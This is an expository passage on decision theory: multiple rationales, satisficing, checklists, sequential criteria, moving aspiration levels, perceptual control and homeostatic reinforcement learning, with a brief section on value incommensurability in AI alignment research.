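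Under a slightly different rule, she buys the most ethical coffee if its ethics score is above 4, and otherwise the one that suits her best. She still has two motives, but a single ordering fits all her choices. Coffees that score above 4 for ethics come first, ranked by that score, and the rest follow, ranked by how much they suit her.

### How many rationales are too many

Some set of rationales fits any choice function, since the modeller could write a separate ordering for every menu. Kalai and colleagues prove that for N options, N − 1 rationales are always enough:

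1. Take any option b that the agent does not pick from the full menu.
2. For each of the other N − 1 options, write an ordering that puts that option first and b second. The rest can follow in any order.
3. If the agent picks something other than b from a menu, the ordering that starts with it explains the choice.
4. If she picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so at least one option x is missing. In the ordering that starts with x, b is then the best option available.

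For the man with the three desserts, b can be pie. One ordering is brownies, pie, crème caramel, and the other is crème caramel, pie, brownies. The second explains why he takes pie when the only alternative is brownies, but it ranks crème caramel first, which nobody had offered him and which he may dislike. Each of the 24 possible choice functions on three desserts has a pair of rationales that explains it, so we learn nothing about him from the fact that two rationales can explain his choices.

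With more options, a small number of rationales becomes informative. As N grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 rationales can explain tends to zero, and the proof implies that it is below 0.2% with 20 options. If someone picked from each menu by drawing lots, explaining their choices would almost certainly take 19 rationales. If two rationales can explain a real person's choices, those choices follow some pattern, even if we don't know what it is.

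This is why Kalai and colleagues treat a large number of rationales as a sign of a poor explanation. With N − 1 rationales, the modeller can wait to see what the agent picks and then name an ordering that ranks it first. If there are only two rationales, the agent's choice from a menu of ten desserts must be one of at most two, even if we don't know which rationale applies.

Explaining the choices of the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake requires log₂ N rationales for N slices, rounded up to a whole number. For slices of sizes 1 to 4, two are enough. From best to worst, one ranks the sizes 3, 4, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. If both big slices (3 and 4) are on the plate, he takes size 3, as the first ordering predicts. If there is only one big slice, he takes the larger of the small slices available, as the second predicts. If there are only the two small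 slices, he takes size 1, as the first predicts. A thousand slices would require only ten rationales, but his habit is no more complicated with a thousand slices than with four, and neither of these two orderings resembles a motive that anyone might have. One utility function with a penalty for looking greedy explains his choices much better, though one can't find it by counting orderings.

The number of rationales is even less helpful for a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale. With 100 possible candidates, explaining her choices takes more than 40 rationales and perhaps as many as 91, although her rule is simple. Kalai and colleagues think two opposed rationales that she tries to balance on every ballot would explain her choices better. Their model can't represent such a balance, because it applies only one rationale to each menu.

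They also accept that a small number of rationales doesn't by itself make a good explanation. Two rationales explain the diner's choices well partly because the rule for switching between them is simple. He uses one if frog's legs are on the menu and the other if they aren't. If the menus on which he used each rationale had nothing in common, there would still be only two rationales, but nobody could predict what he would order.

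### Finding and limiting the number

When a single ordering fits someone's choices, one can easily find it by asking her to choose from all the options, removing what she picks, and repeating until nothing is left. Finding the smallest number of rationales is much harder. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) prove in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that this problem is NP-complete if the records can cover any collection of menus. One can quickly check whether a proposed set of rationales fits, but no known method finds the smallest set in a reasonable time in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

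Their proof starts from another problem known to be hard, which amounts to seating guests at as few tables as possible so that everyone at a table knows everyone else. Each guest corresponds to a recorded choice and each table to a rationale. Two choices can't share a rationale if the agent turned down in each what she took in the other, just as two strangers can't share a table.

If the records cover every menu and the agent picks one option from each, the time needed grows only a little faster than a polynomial in the size of the records. Even so, with only ten desserts, the simple search that Apesteguia and Ballester describe could still have to go through more than 10⁵² lists of orderings. Some patterns are easier, including those produced by applying two criteria in order.

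In other models, several selves contribute to every choice, and how their preferences combine can depend on the menu. The range model has this form if we treat each attribute as a self. Ambrus and Rozen (2012), in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, devised a measure of how irrational someone's choices are. They found that, under an assumption about the scale of the utilities and leaving aside special cases, a modeller needs at most five selves, or "reasons", for every "mistake". Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, conclude that without a limit on the number of selves, a researcher can typically test nothing, even knowing exactly how the selves' preferences combine. For a couple buying a car, the limit is obviously two, but nobody can count the selves inside one person. The modeller therefore has to commit to a number, or preferably to a list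 of named motives, before looking at the choices.

### Values without a common scale

People may care about things that have no common measure, which is a better reason to use several utility functions than their ability to fit odd choices. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that everyday choices don't rest on a universal scale of value. People compare options on a particular "covering value", such as research ability, and two covering values are incommensurable if no further scale can measure both.

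Walasek and Brown imagine two candidates for a university post. One has an h-index of 62, which means that 62 of her papers have at least 62 citations each, but her students rate her teaching 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The choice is easy if only research matters, or only teaching. If both matter, the selectors need to know whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching rating. Walasek and Brown think there is no scale for comparing the two.

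The selectors can still use the order of the candidates on each value. Combining these orders is like counting votes in an election, with each order as a ballot. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can always produce a complete and transitive ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair without regard to the other candidates, and not letting one voter decide everything.

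Walasek and Brown illustrate the problem with three flats and seven criteria. Flat 1 has the best location, facilities and lighting. Flat 2 has the lowest rent and the best parking, and flat 3 is the largest and best decorated. A tenant who picks the flat that comes first on the most criteria takes flat 1. Flat 3 has the next-best rent and parking, so if flat 2 becomes unavailable, flat 3 beats flat 1 by four criteria to three. The tenant's choice between flats 1 and 3 therefore depends on whether flat 2 is available, even though her ranking of the flats on each criterion and her way of combining those rankings stay the same.

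The argument depends on whether people are unable to make trade-offs. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thought that difficult trade-offs were a practical problem and that some trade-offs were very easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown reply that people can choose systematically by following rules that never trade one value off against another. If the woman's rule were to deal with any dangerous infection first, for instance, she would accept the treatment without needing a common scale. One could test for such a rule by raising the risk of miscarriage until she refused. If she tolerated a higher risk for a worse infection, she would be trading the danger of the infection off against the risk of miscarriage.

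Walasek and Brown also suggest that many effects of the menu on choice are really changes of covering value. They expect the effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people choosing a phone that battery life matters most. The effects may well disappear, but that would be weak evidence for their view. If only battery life counts, someone with an ordinary utility function also picks the phone with the best battery, whatever else is on the menu.

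A similar disagreement has arisen in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act according to people's values. Many alignment methods infer a single reward or utility function from people's choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that this assumes people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone may be unable to say whether it is better to stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. If an AI system gave both options the same utility, it would advise this person to emigrate as soon as the other country offered a slightly higher salary. If it used a separate number for each value, it could recognise that the choice was still hard.

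Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by each value separately, then combine the evaluations as far as the context allows, and finally act on the resulting preferences, which may have gaps. The second stage can include both unanimity, where people combine their values only where these agree, and multiple rationales, where the context determines which single value they act on. But to predict their choices, a modeller still has to specify when each of these happens.

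### Tiring of something with fixed utility functions

None of these models yet explains why someone tires of a song. In the multiple-rationale model, the choice depends only on the menu, so a listener who chooses from the same playlist every evening should pick the same song in the sixth week as in the first, however many rationales she has.

In the unanimity model, past choices affect later ones, but in the wrong direction, because they lead to repetition instead of switching. Suppose soup is tastier than salad, salad is healthier, and a diner treats yesterday's lunch as her status quo. If she had soup yesterday, she keeps having it, because salad isn't better on both criteria. She switches only if one of her utility functions changes or loses its veto.

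To explain declining value, a model needs a rule for how consumption changes each function's weight or which function is in control. Walasek and Brown note that nobody finds it mysterious when a person prefers fries while hungry and a sorbet while thirsty. Suppose fries score 5 for satisfying hunger and 1 for satisfying thirst, and a sorbet scores 1 and 5. With a weight of 0.7 on hunger and 0.3 on thirst, fries are worth 3.8 and the sorbet 2.2, so the person eats the fries. If eating them lowers the weight on hunger to 0.3 and raises the weight on thirst to 0.7, the values swap and she prefers the sorbet. If the weight on hunger then recovers half of the remaining gap to 0.7 each hour, and the weight on thirst falls by the same amount, the two options are worth the same after one hour and she prefers fries again after two.

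Her two utility functions stay the same all afternoon, and the change comes entirely from the weights. As with a satiation stock, the modeller must specify how much a portion of fries lowers the weight on hunger and how quickly that weight recovers. Without such a rule, one could explain any change of mind by saying that a different self took over.

Having several functions is still useful here, because they predict which other goods lose value. Fries reduce hunger, so they should also make bread less attractive, even if she hasn't had any bread for a month. A model with a separate satiation stock for each food would not predict that. But a song can become boring while she enjoys other music as much as before. A lower weight on music in general can't explain this, because it would reduce the value of every song. The modeller has to record how often she has heard that song, and with such a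 record a single utility function would be enough.

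## Constraints and thresholds applied in sequence

A tenant with several utility functions has to score every flat on each of them. She could save effort by requiring a lift and a rent of at most €1,200 a month, then taking the first flat that qualifies. Someone who chooses this way often still has a utility function, even though they never ask which option is best. Only certain kinds of filter can make the choice between two options depend on a third.

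### Good enough

Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the standard theory demands too much of people. It requires them to know what each action could lead to, value every outcome, rank all the values consistently and often know the probabilities too. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested that people instead use an aspiration level to divide satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and take the first satisfactory option they find. He later called this "satisficing".

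In Simon's example, a man selling his house considers any price above $15,000 satisfactory. He would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and classing prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory can't represent that preference. Simon replied that offers for a house usually come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer more. The lowest price he should accept is what he can expect to get by waiting. If he must sell tomorrow, and the best offer then will be $12,000 or $20,000 with equal chances, he should accept anything above $16,000 today. With more days left, he would need to know the probabilities of the offers on each day. Simon thought a seller without this knowledge would start with a high price and adjust it as the offers came in.

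People can also have several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing jobs may want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and accept a job that meets all three standards without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. This can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking only for a move that clearly led to a win. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves from such a position, and he had to examine fewer than 100.

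Simon distinguished satisficing from maximisation that accounts for the time and effort of searching, because people generally don't know how much time and effort they will need. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality* that including the time and effort of computation in the utility function leads back to the standard maximisation problem. But an agent who had to work out how much thinking was worthwhile would face a harder problem than the original one.

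### Aspects and constraints

In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, people narrow their options by one aspect at a time. A tenant might think of balconies and drop every flat without one, then think of lifts and drop every flat without a lift, until only one flat remains. Once she drops a flat for lacking a balcony, she does not reconsider it, however spacious or bright it is. She is more likely to think early of the aspects that matter most to her, but the order is partly random.

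Computer scientists distinguish between hard and soft constraints. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, give the example of a timetable in which activity A must come before activity B. With a hard constraint, a timetable is either feasible or not. A soft constraint gives each combination of times a grade, and the computer searches for the timetable with the best overall grade.

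Under the "fuzzy" rule for combining grades, an option is only as good as its worst grade, which suits decisions where safety matters. Under the "weighted" rule, the best option is the one with the lowest total penalty. If one flat scores 9 for quietness and 3 for light, and another scores 5 for both, the fuzzy rule ranks the second flat higher because its worst grade is 5 rather than 3. If the penalty is the number of points by which each score falls short of 10, the weighted rule ranks the first flat higher because its total penalty is 8 rather than 10. Both rules give each flat a number that doesn't depend on the other flats, so soft constraints of this kind are a utility function. Hard constraints give a much coarser one, with 1 for feasible options and 0 for the rest.

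In their work on making artificial agents follow ethical principles, Loreggia and colleagues suggest that hard constraints suit theories that classify actions as permissible, impermissible or obligatory. They define an action as obligatory if it is the only one that satisfies all the constraints. A permissible action can therefore become obligatory when another is no longer available, even though the constraints and the set of acceptable actions stay the same.

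A utility function over whole meals can represent a rule such as "red wine rather than white if the meal includes meat". The preferred wine depends on the food, but the food is part of the outcome being ranked. The function can rank beef with red wine above beef with white, and fish with white above fish with red.

### Choosing by checklist

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, studied filters in a general form. A checklist is an ordered list of properties P(1), P(2) and so on, where each property is the set of options that have it. The agent starts with the whole menu S, so the first set of survivors is M₀ = S. At step i, she checks whether any survivor has property P(i):

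- If at least one does, she discards those that don't, so Mᵢ is the part of Mᵢ₋₁ that lies in P(i).
- If none does, she discards nothing, so Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁.

A standard checklist may be finite or have one property for each whole number, but on every menu the eliminations must end after a finite number of steps. The agent chooses whatever is left.

Their example is a buyer at a used-car lot who states her maximum price, then asks for a manual gearbox, then a sports car, then an Italian one, and drives away in a red Alfa Romeo. Suppose her limit is $30,000, her fifth property is being red, and the lot has four cars:

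| Car | Under $30,000 | Manual | Sports car | Italian | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfa Romeo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mazda | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fiat | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ferrari | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The price eliminates the Ferrari. All the others are manual, so the second property eliminates nothing. The third eliminates the Fiat and the fourth eliminates the Mazda, which leaves the Alfa Romeo. If someone else has already bought the Alfa Romeo, the Mazda is the only car left after the third step, so she buys it even though it isn't Italian or red.

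Under this description, she would buy the Ferrari if it were the only car there. To model a limit she won't exceed, we can add the option of leaving without a car and give it the first property but none of the others. She would then go home rather than buy a car that costs too much.

### The utility function behind the checklist

The buyer doesn't seem to weigh anything against anything else. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd contrasted such "fast and frugal" heuristics with the "demonic" rationality of someone who maximises utility. Yet Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone with a standard checklist does maximise a utility function:

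1. Write a row of digits for each option, with 1 for every property that it has and 0 for every property that it lacks. The Alfa Romeo is 11111, the Mazda 11100, the Fiat 11011 and the Ferrari 01111.
2. Compare two rows at the first place where they differ. If both options reach that step, the one with the 0 goes out. The agent therefore chooses the option whose row comes first when 1 counts before 0, as in a dictionary.
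3. Turn each row into a number by giving an option 1/3 for the first property, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. An early property is then worth more than all the later ones together. The first gives 1/3, for example, and all the rest add up to at most 1/6.
4. The option with the highest number is therefore the one that survives.

Multiplying the numbers by 243 to remove the fractions gives 121 for the Alfa Romeo, 117 for the Mazda, 112 for the Fiat and 40 for the Ferrari. The buyer would make the same choices by picking the available car with the highest number. Her choices satisfy contraction consistency because removing other cars from the lot doesn't change a car's row of digits.

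The result also covers infinitely long checklists. No utility function represents the preferences of the flat buyer who looks at light only to break exact ties in quietness, so a standard checklist can't reproduce them. If quietness varies continuously, she needs infinitely many properties to detect every difference in it, and she never gets to the properties about light.

A utility function can also represent satisficing if the threshold and the order of search are both fixed. Suppose a tenant always views flats in alphabetical order by street and takes the first satisfactory one, or the best one if none is satisfactory. A utility function that ranks the satisfactory flats alphabetically, and below them the unsatisfactory ones by quality, describes her choices perfectly but gives very little information about how much she would like living in any of the flats.

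### The partial converse

Mandler and colleagues prove that every utility maximiser has a checklist if all the menus are finite. Suppose someone always wants the longest piece of rope. Her checklist can consist of properties of the form "at least q metres long", with one property for every fraction q, listed in any order. There is a fraction between any two different lengths, so she eventually reaches a property that the longer piece has and the shorter one lacks. With finitely many pieces, she needs only finitely many steps.

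Choosing by checklist can fail on infinite menus. Suppose a shop will cut any length up to √2 metres and the agent wants the longest piece. Each step leaves all the lengths from some fraction up to √2, so no step leaves √2 alone. Other cut-offs don't solve the problem, because any list of them omits some possible maximum length. However, the surviving lengths get closer and closer to the best one. If we define the agent's choice as whatever survives every step of an endless list, choosing by checklist is exactly equivalent to maximising utility.

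Checklists can also be remarkably short. To separate eight levels of preference, with 8 the best, the agent could ask first for level 8, then for level 7 and so on, which takes seven properties. Three are enough:

- P(1) contains levels 8, 7, 6 and 5.
- P(2) contains levels 8, 7, 4 and 3.
- P(3) contains levels 8, 6, 4 and 2.

From a menu with levels 6, 5 and 3, the first property leaves 6 and 5, the second changes nothing, and the third leaves 6. From levels 4, 3 and 1, the first changes nothing, the second leaves 4 and 3, and the third leaves 4. Every level has its own row of three digits, and there are 2³ = 8 such rows. Each additional property doubles the number of rows, so 20 properties give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, enough for a million levels of preference. If the agent checked for one level at a time, it would need 999,999 properties to distinguish a million levels.

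Mandler and colleagues conclude that checklists are "a fast and frugal way to maximize utility". A checklist is certainly fast once the agent has it, but short ones may be hard to find. The third property above groups the best level with the second worst. In a list of 20 properties, the last would contain every other level from top to bottom, and it is hard to see how anyone could recognise it without already knowing the whole ranking.

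Mandler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a medical example. Under a rule for treating young children with pneumonia, the doctor checks first whether the fever has lasted less than two days, then whether the child is under three, and prescribes a certain antibiotic only if neither is true. One can compress these checks into a single property, "the treatment that the rule recommends for this child", but a doctor who could already identify that treatment wouldn't need the rule.

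### Criteria that compare the options

Whatever its length, a fixed checklist can't explain why a third dessert changes the choice between the first two. Each property belongs to an option regardless of what else is on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, consider filters that compare options with one another. Their agent has two criteria, which she applies in the same order to every menu. First she discards every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion. Then she chooses the survivor that no other survivor beats on the second. If max(S; P) is the set of options in S that nothing else in S beats on criterion P, her choice is

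max(max(S; P₁); P₂).

Suppose that on the first criterion z beats x, and no other pair is ranked. On the second, x beats y and y beats z. Her choices are then:

| Menu | Left after the first criterion | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | x |
| y, z | y, z | y |
| x, z | z | z |
| x, y, z | y, z | y |

She chooses x from the menu {x, y}, but y from {x, y, z}. When z is available, the first criterion eliminates x because z beats it, and the second then selects y over z. No utility function fits these choices, even though both criteria stay the same.

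Manzini and Mariotti illustrate this with an arbitrator who has to pick one of three possible divisions, x, y and z. She won't choose x if z is available, because z leaves somebody better off than x does and nobody worse off. Otherwise she chooses the fairest division, and x is fairer than y, which is fairer than z. Her procedure seems sensible, but her choices between pairs form a cycle: she picks x over y, y over z, and z over x.

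The first criterion has to leave some pairs unranked, or it would settle every choice by itself. It also has to compare the options with each other. In the 2005 version of Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, a cautious investor "first eliminates those that are too risky" and then picks the portfolio with the highest expected return. If "too risky" means above a fixed level of risk, she is using an ordinary checklist, and a utility function can represent her choices. The journal version, published in 2007, changed the wording to portfolios that are too risky "relative to others available". Under that rule, the presence of a very safe portfolio can lead her to eliminate a moderately risky one that she would otherwise have bought.

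### What a sequence of criteria can't explain

An agent may apply more than two criteria in sequence, but some patterns of choice remain impossible however many she applies. Suppose she chooses one option over each of the others when they are offered in pairs. In each pair, the first criterion that ranks the two options must favour the one she chooses. On a larger menu, no other option can therefore eliminate that option before being eliminated by it, so she must choose it there too. Manzini and Mariotti show that such an agent violates contraction consistency only if her pairwise choices contain a cycle.

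The man with the desserts chooses pie over brownies, but brownies when crème caramel is also available. A sequence of criteria can explain this if he would choose crème caramel over pie and brownies over crème caramel. It can't if he would choose pie over crème caramel, because an option chosen over each of the others in pairs must also be chosen when all are available. Similarly, it can explain the diner who orders steak only when the menu has frog's legs, provided that he prefers frog's legs to chicken, but not if he finds them disgusting. It also can't explain the guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, because he would choose the smallest of three slices over either of the others in a pair, but not when all three are on the plate.

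These limits make the model easier to refute than the multiple-rationale model. There are 24 possible choice functions on three desserts. Two rationales could explain all of them, but a sequence of criteria explains only 12 and a single ranking only 6.

For two criteria, Manzini and Mariotti found a complete test with two conditions. First, if the agent chooses the same option from each of two menus, she must also choose it from the two combined. Second, if she chooses steak over fish when they are the only dishes, and still chooses steak when a long list of pizzas is added, she must not choose fish when only a few of those pizzas are added. If there is no reason on the long list to reject steak in favour of fish, there is none on a part of it either. Checking a set of choice records is much harder with three or more criteria. *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*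 (Demuynck, 2010) proves that this problem is NP-complete, like the problem of finding the smallest number of rationales.

When two criteria fit someone's choices, a different pair may fit them too. In the example above, we could move "y beats z" from the second criterion to the first. With all three options available, z would then eliminate x and y would eliminate z in the same step, which leaves y as before. The choices from pairs don't change either. To identify the criteria, an observer needs evidence besides the choices.

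### Cut-offs and orders that change

A threshold makes choices depend on the menu if it is set relative to the options available. Few people would give up a much better flat to save €5 a month, but they might well refuse to pay €150 a month more than the cheapest flat costs. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) builds on an idea Tversky proposed in 1969. At each step, the agent drops every option that falls short of the best remaining one by more than a fixed margin.

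Suppose a tenant looks first at rent, with a margin of €100, and then takes the largest flat that is left:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x | €1,150 | 90 m² |
| y | €1,080 | 70 m² |
| z | €1,000 | 50 m² |

If only x and y are available, the rents differ by €70, so she ignores the difference and takes x. If z is also available, x costs €150 more than the cheapest flat, so she drops it. She keeps y, which costs only €80 more, and takes it because it is larger than z. Adding z eliminates x on the first criterion, as in the three-option example. A tenant with a fixed limit of €1,100 would not take x when y was available, with or without z.

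Manzini and Mariotti prove that, with finitely many options, choosing with margins like this can produce the same choices as applying a sequence of comparisons, as long as no single comparison contains a cycle. At each step, the agent only needs to sort the options into good, neutral and bad.

Choices can also change because the list itself changes. Mandler and colleagues describe a customer who chooses a camera by looking first for those on the top shelf, then for those that cost $225 to $250, and then for black ones. She may buy different cameras in two shops that stock the same models on different shelves. This is an effect of the frame, not the menu. If she put price first, the shelves would matter only among cameras in her price range.

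In elimination by aspects, the agent checks aspects in a random order, as if she drew a checklist at random before each choice. Every checklist corresponds to a utility function, so she behaves as if she drew a utility function at random. She may therefore choose pie today and brownies tomorrow from the same menu. Two similar flats can also reduce each other's chances of being chosen, as they did for the tenant who chose by the first quality she thought of.

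But for any order of aspects she might draw, a new option either leaves her choice unchanged or becomes her choice. So adding crème caramel can never make her more likely to take brownies. If an experiment finds that a third option raises the share of one of the first two, a random order of aspects can't explain the result unless the new option also changes which aspects she thinks of.

### Aspirations that move

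Fixed filters are no better at explaining why a good loses value. Suppose a listener rates a song 7 out of 10 and plays anything that scores at least 5. If neither number changes, the song passes the filter every week.

Simon suggested, in what he called a vague principle, that aspiration levels rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they don't. If the listener's threshold rises by one point each time she finds something good enough, it reaches 8 after three plays of the song, and she starts to look for something better. If she finds nothing, the threshold falls and the song becomes acceptable again.

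The result depends on how the threshold moves. Suppose it moves halfway to the score of whatever she last played, as the habit stock did with past consumption. If she keeps playing the song that scores 7, the threshold rises from 5 to 6, 6.5, 6.75 and so on but never passes 7, so the song is always good enough. She rejects it only after playing a better one. If she plays a song that scores 9 when her threshold is 6.75, the threshold rises to about 7.9, and the old song no longer qualifies.

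In both versions, the song still scores 7, so she likes it as much as before, and she would also reject an unfamiliar song with the same score. A higher threshold can explain why someone used to good music becomes hard to please, but it doesn't explain why she is tired of one song and happy with another that is no better. To explain that, the modeller has to lower the familiar song's score or give it its own threshold.

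The economist Reinhard Selten turned moving aspirations into a more definite procedure called aspiration adaptation theory, which he began developing with Heinz Sauermann in the 1960s. The agent has several goals with no common scale and an aspiration level for each. If some option meets all the levels, she finds the most urgent goal whose level can still be raised and raises it by one step. She repeats this until no further increase is possible. If no option meets the current levels, she lowers the level of the goal designated as her "retreat variable".

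Suppose the flats on the market score (7, 4) and (5, 6) for quietness and light, and quietness is the more urgent goal. A tenant who starts with minimum levels of (4, 4) can raise quietness to 7. She can't raise either level any further, so she takes the first flat. Another tenant, who is used to more light, starts with (4, 5). She can raise quietness only to 5, because the quieter flat isn't bright enough for her. She then raises light to 6 and takes the second flat. The tenants have the same goals in the same order of urgency and differ only in their starting levels. Neither has to decide how many points of light a point of quietness is worth.

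A threshold that moves during a search can also produce menu effects that no sequence of criteria can explain. Suppose a tenant scores each flat and takes the first one that meets her threshold, which starts at 8 and falls by one point after each refusal. If an agent shows her a flat that scores 7 and then one that scores 9, she refuses the first, her threshold falls to 7, and she takes the second. If the agent first shows her a flat that scores 3, her threshold has already fallen to 7 when she sees the flat that scores 7, so she takes it and never sees the one that scores 9. Yet she would choose the flat that scores 9 over either of the others if the agent showed her only those two, in the same order.

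Here the dreadful flat only needs to come first, so one could test this explanation by showing it last. It doesn't need to resemble the flat she takes, as decision field theory would require. The size of the effect is harder to predict because, as Giarlotta and Petralia report, there is still no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels move. A small difference in the rule for lowering the threshold can matter. If the tenant lowered hers by only half a point after each refusal, it would be 7.5 after the dreadful flat, and she would hold out for the best one.

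## Set points and tolerances

An aspiration level is only a minimum, so no flat can be too quiet for the tenant. But people can have too much of many things they need, such as heat and food. Some theorists therefore think that people and animals keep many variables near target values, called set points, rather than trying to maximise any total. The most precise version of this theory still gives the agent a utility function over the states of its own body.

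### Controlling a perception

William Powers based a general theory of psychology on this idea in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. According to his perceptual control theory, people vary their movements to control what they perceive. For example, a driver keeps the car looking centred in its lane. If a crosswind pushes it to the left, she turns the wheel to the right until the car looks centred again, without having decided on any particular angle.

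The basic unit of the theory is a negative feedback loop:

1. The agent perceives the current value of some variable, such as the temperature of a room.
2. She compares it with the set point. The difference is the error.
3. She acts to reduce the error, and acts more strongly when it is larger.

Suppose the set point is 20°C, the room is at 16°C, and the heating closes half the gap every minute. The temperature rises to 18°C, then 19°C, then 19.5°C. Someone who wanted as much warmth as possible would heat the room well past 20°C, and someone who only wanted at least 18°C would stop after a minute. If an open window also cools the room by one degree a minute, the temperature settles at 18°C, where the heating adds as much warmth as the window removes. An observer who recorded only the final temperature would guess a set point two degrees too low.

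Powers arranged these loops in a hierarchy, in which each loop acts by changing the set points of the loops below it. The driver's wish to arrive by six determines the speed she tries to keep, and that target speed determines how hard she presses the pedal. The hierarchy is stable only if the higher loops work more slowly than the lower ones.

Two loops can also pull the same variable in different directions. Suppose a tenant wants 20°C for comfort and 16°C because of her heating bill, and a one-degree error has the same effect in each loop. The room settles at 18°C, where the two effects cancel out. The sum of the squared errors is also smallest at 18°C, so she behaves as if she were minimising that sum, although she never calculates it. She can't settle halfway between pie and brownies, so the theory needs a further rule for choosing from a menu.

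### Within tolerance

The LessWrong commenter pjeby, influenced by Powers, proposed a looser version for everyday decisions. In his view, people mostly act to keep what they expect to perceive, including their own feelings, within tolerable ranges. Someone choosing an ice cream rejects one because it costs too much, another because the nuts would upset her stomach and a third because it is too big. She takes one that has none of these problems, without scoring the flavours.

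An opponent asked what people choose when several options are within tolerance, and what they choose when none is. pjeby answered, not entirely seriously, that in the first case they take whatever occurs to them first, and in the second they waffle or try to avoid deciding.

Taking the first tolerable option is satisficing with upper limits as well as lower ones. If the flavours always come to mind in the same order, a utility function represents the customer's choices, as it did for the tenant who viewed flats alphabetically. If the order changes, her choice can change even though her tolerances stay the same.

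Waffling is less satisfactory as an answer, because people do eventually choose between bad options. Another commenter suggested that stress widens the range of what they will accept. Someone who craves ice cream in the desert reconciles himself to going without, and may avoid deserts in future. What people choose then depends on how their tolerances widen. Suppose a customer tolerates a price of up to €4 and a cup of up to 200 grams, and the shop has only two cups left:

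| Cup | Price | Size | Over the price limit | Over the size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €6.00 | 200 g | €2.00 | 0 g |
| Large | €5.50 | 275 g | €1.50 | 75 g |

If she raises both limits together, by 50 grams for every €1, the large cup becomes acceptable first, at €5.50 and 275 grams. If she instead counts 50 grams as €1 and adds up how far each cup exceeds the limits, the small cup is €2 over and the large one €3 over, so she takes the small one. The two rules disagree, but she has a utility function under either, because each rule gives every cup a number that doesn't depend on the other cup.

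A commenter made the same point in general terms by defining utility as minus the amount by which an option exceeds the tolerances. pjeby replied that people can trade an excess in one variable for an excess in another only with conscious effort, and that doing so is more like barter than like exchanging money. He thought people's preferences leave many pairs of options unranked, and that a single number hides the cases where they would need to stop and think.

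This may well describe how people hesitate, but it is hard to establish from their answers. One of pjeby's opponents said he would want about $5 an ounce to eat garlic ice cream. He admitted that a better estimate might be anything from $30 down to minus 50 cents (meaning he would pay to eat it). He may have no definite preference within that range, as pjeby would say, or he may have one that he doesn't know very well.

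pjeby accepted that some utility function could reproduce human behaviour, as timtyler's wrapper does, but he thought it would require much more information than a list of a person's interests and tolerances. That could be true. To check it, someone would have to write down the tolerances in advance, together with the rules for what happens inside and outside them.

### Drive and reward

The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did write such rules down, for animals that learn how to satisfy their bodily needs. The agent's internal state H is a list of variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, and each variable hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*. The agent's "drive" measures how far the state is from the set points:

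D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how sharply drive increases with distance. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The agent then uses reinforcement learning to find out, by trial and error, which actions produce the most reward.

The simplest useful case is squared distance, with n = 2 and m = 1. Suppose a diner's food level has a set point of 10 and is now 4, and each serving raises it by 3:

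| Serving | Food level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |

She should stop after two servings, because the third takes her past the set point. She is also cautious under this model, because one serving for certain is worth 27 to her, while an even chance of two servings or none is worth half of 36, or 18.

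With squared distance, the drives for food and water add up, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n > m > 1, because one need reduces the value of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first serving is still worth 27 to a diner who isn't thirsty. If she is also 6 units short of water, the serving reduces her drive from about 50.9 to 37.1, so it is worth only 13.8. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and remark that people don't play chess when they are hungry.

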